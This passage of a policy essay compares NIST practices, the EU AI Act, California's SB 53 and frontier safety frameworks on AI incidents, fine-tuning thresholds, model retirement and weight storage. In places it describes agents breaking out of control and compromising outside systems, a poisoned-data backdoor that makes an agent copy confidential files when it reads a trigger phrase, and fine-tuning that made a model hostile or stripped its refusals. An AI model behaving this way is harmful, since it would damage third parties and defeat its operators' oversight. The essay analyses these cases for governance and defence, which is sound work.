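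Under these practices, a developer notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those who were not the final target. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the developer also gives timelines and transcripts to the victims' security staff and shares lessons with evaluators and infrastructure providers. Before starting a training run or a test, the developer assesses the risks and gets approval from its leadership. The Russian-language article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) also lists supply-chain controls among the preparations.

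In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, objects that the practices are for organisations that train or test agents, while the victims were doing neither. He says a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet while the models were told that they were in an offline simulation. He also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach.

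He is right that the document gives victims little advice on defending themselves. But calling them "not covered" goes too far, because the developer is supposed to notify them and help them investigate. The delays he lists are a better argument for a binding deadline. California's 15-day deadline applies to reports to the state, so a developer could meet it before the victim had heard anything.

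The agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes some supply-chain attacks. It covers cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An action directed by an attacker counts as instructed, even if the operator knew nothing about it. For example, a developer might buy poisoned data and use it to train an agent, which then copies confidential files whenever it reads a certain phrase. If an attacker uses the phrase, the theft is not a control incident, though it may well be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

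Distinguishing an agent that ignores its instructions from one that an attacker controls is useful once investigators know the cause, because the two need different remedies. But on the first day they may look the same. A developer that waited to learn the cause before shutting down similar agents and saving logs could lose the evidence it needed. It would be safer to apply the practices in both cases until the cause is clear.

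### Deployers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on those models. The documentation must help these companies understand what the model can and can't do, and comply with their own duties. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input and output formats, and the type and provenance of its training data.

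According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers that sign the Code's transparency chapter commit to keeping this documentation up to date. They also agree to answer requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release.

If the claims company sells its assistant in the EU, it can now fill in some of the right-hand column of its inventory. It could learn, for example, that the training data came from web pages, licensed datasets and user conversations. It might not learn which websites or datasets were used, or whether they included the published tests. Updated documentation might show that the developer released a new version the week the errors rose, but it probably wouldn't explain why that version was worse at car insurance.

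Only companies that integrate the model into their own systems have this right, so an insurer that only uses the finished assistant has to ask the claims company. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

A company can also take on the developer's duties by accident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer outside the EU has explicitly excluded its model's use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's legal provider. This makes it important to read the licence of a free model before using it.

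California requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and general restrictions. Anyone can read the report, including a small company with no bargaining power, but deployers have no right to request more information.

### Fine-tuners

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model doesn't automatically become responsible for it under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes the provider of a new model only if it modifies the original using more than one third of the computing power that the developer used to train it.

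The claims company's position shows how high the threshold is. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters that the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so the original training took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and one third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The company trains on its 200,000 claims three times, at 2,000 tokens per claim, which makes 1.2 billion tokens:

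6 × 70 billion × 1.2 billion ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ operations.

This is about 0.008 per cent of the original compute. The company would need more than 800 million claims to reach the threshold in the same way.

A fine-tuner often doesn't know how much compute the developer used. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the fine-tuner can then use a fixed substitute threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is one third of 10²³ operations, the amount at which the law presumes that a model is general-purpose. For a model with systemic risk, it is one third of 10²⁵, the amount at which the law presumes that risk. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the substitute is about 1/63 of the real threshold. The claims company is far below both, but a company doing much more training could become a provider just because the developer had kept its compute secret.

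Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. It would have to document the data and training it added, but not the original developer's work. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model. A developer therefore can't escape responsibility for a model by hiring another company to fine-tune it.

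In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This is reasonable if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile by training it on about 6,000 examples. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on the model above would take roughly 0.00002 per cent of its original compute. Somebody who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result will almost certainly stay below the threshold.

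The rule that Williams and colleagues propose would cover that person, because it depends partly on whether a fine-tuner knowingly alters the safeguards. SB 53 would not cover them, because although fine-tuning counts towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a fine-tuner is a frontier developer only if it uses that much compute itself. The claims company would have to use about 200,000 times as much training compute to qualify.

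### Retirement

These AI laws set no minimum notice period for withdrawing a model. Notice depends either on the contract and the provider's deprecation page, as it did when OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, or on rules for the customer's industry. An EU insurer with a transition period in its contract is much better protected than a shop whose chatbot runs on the same model.

The law can also cause a withdrawal. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information about a model, demand access to it, or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could leave deployers with little time to switch models.

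ISO/IEC 42001 is weaker on retirement than on suppliers. Its life-cycle controls cover requirements, design, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation and event logs, but none is specifically about retirement. Decommissioning appears in a control on staff, under which an organisation documents the skills it needs for that work. An organisation could pass an audit with good logs and suitably skilled staff but no plan for telling customers that a model is about to be retired. Govern 1.7 covers retirement more directly, although nobody audits it.

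The ten-year rule for documentation helps after a developer retires a model. If a claimant sues in 2031 over a decision from 2027, the developer should still have the model's documentation, even if it withdrew the model in 2028. But the documentation describes the model in general, so the insurer would still need its own records to explain the decision.

### Stored weights

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the clearest rule about retired weights. A developer must protect a model with systemic risk until it releases the weights publicly or deletes them securely, even if it has taken the model out of service. This closes a gap in Anthropic's own documents, which let the company leave a retired model out of its Risk Reports.

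The duty does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for most old models, but less so for one that is mediocre overall and unusually good at one dangerous task. For example, a retired model might be worse than a downloadable one at writing, mathematics and programming, but better at designing viruses. The developer should not treat the retired model as inferior, because a thief would want it for designing viruses. The exemption would be safer if it required a comparison for each dangerous capability.

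SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased model weights. This seems to cover a retired hosted model for as long as the developer keeps its weights. But a developer in California or the EU may still choose whether to keep or delete them, unless a court or regulator orders otherwise.

NIST's October practices favour having developers preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments and logs after an incident, to the extent that investigators need them. National Law Review advises companies to work out before an incident how to reconcile this with their deletion schedules, their duties to preserve evidence for lawsuits, and privacy law. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants raised the same difficulty about prompts and outputs, which may contain sensitive information.

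For example, a developer's policy might be to delete customers' requests after 30 days. If it discovers on day 25 that an agent has broken into another company, it has five days to stop the deletion. It would help to have a switch that suspends deletion for the affected accounts and a named person who can use it.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Low overall scores for frontier frameworks are not evidence that they neglect suppliers and retirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. It gave a quotation, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

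The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The researchers also combined the best score any developer achieved on each criterion, which gave 54 per cent. A developer with the median score could therefore triple it by copying what its competitors already promise. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best was 75 per cent and the median 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

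The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. None of the headings is about suppliers, deployers, fine-tuners, retirement or deletion. Some criteria are indirectly relevant. Measures against the theft of weights also protect stored weights, and the researchers want developers to check that safeguards keep working throughout a model's life. Still, a framework could score highly without any plan for suppliers, and adding an excellent retirement plan might barely raise its score.

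The assessors also based their criteria on a risk management framework that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to develop. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. Several frameworks have changed since, including Anthropic's, which was rewritten two months later.

Stelling and colleagues found that developers often qualify important actions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether a developer has kept a commitment. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's provisions on outside evaluators have this weakness. Adding a chapter on suppliers in the same style would not make a framework much easier to enforce.

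### Should frontier frameworks cover more?

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their frameworks to the most serious risks and leave other matters to separate documents. California's legislators made a similar choice when they required frameworks only for catastrophic risk.

One practical reason for this is that the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release have limited time, and they shouldn't spend it on a website analytics contract or a list of retirement dates. A contract can also protect a customer better than a framework does, because the customer can sue if a developer breaks a contractual promise of sixty days' notice, but may only be able to complain if the promise was made in a voluntary framework.

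Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley take a broader approach. Their profile applies the AI RMF to developers of general-purpose models and gives guidance on both decommissioning and catastrophic risks. Tse and colleagues take a similar approach to fine-tuning in their framework for open-weight models. Both groups treat what happens outside the developer's own tests as part of managing severe risk, though neither argues that a developer should put its full schedule for retiring models into its safety policy.

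Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, take a position between the two. They compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its adaptation to AI, ISO/IEC 23894. They credit the frameworks with concrete thresholds and quick revisions, whereas ISO reviews its standards only about every five years. But they find the standards more systematic in identifying risks and justifying decisions.

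They recommend that future standards for frontier AI include criteria for deciding which risks are in scope, such as how plausible, severe, measurable and immediate a risk is. A developer could still leave suppliers out under such criteria, but it would have to explain why. Their comparison doesn't settle whether the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001 belong in a frontier framework, because they set that standard aside as covering how an organisation runs all its processes, not only risk management.

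The critics' best argument accepts that frontier safety frameworks are meant to address only catastrophic risk. A catastrophe can begin with a data vendor that sells poisoned documents, a fine-tuner who removes a model's refusals, or a thief who copies weights from an archive, so these threats belong in the frameworks for the same reason that dangerous capabilities do.

This suggests that a framework should cover any failure by an outside party, or with an old model, that would undermine the developer's argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That would include failures involving training data vendors, cloud hosts that store weights, open releases and the storage of dangerous models. It would not include the Mixpanel breach that affected OpenAI or the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Emergency withdrawal is the hardest case, because the disruption is not itself a catastrophe as the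 framework defines it, but fear of causing it could delay the shutdown of a dangerous model.

Critics also object that separate documents don't get the same oversight as a framework. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers the main procedures in its policy, so a broken promise on its security page might go unnoticed. A developer could keep the documents separate but list in its framework the ones it relies on, name the person responsible for each, and include changes to them in the same review.

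Oversight of the framework itself has significant flaws, though. Anthropic removed the deletion clause from its main policy without mentioning it in the changelog, and Stelling and colleagues found that developers had weakened other commitments without a clear justification.

In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Moving a promise about suppliers into the framework could therefore make it enforceable by the state, as critics want. But it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to replace "we will inspect every cloud host twice a year" with "we may inspect cloud hosts as appropriate". A law that specified a few of these duties itself, such as keeping records of who supplied the training data, would leave developers less room to weaken them.
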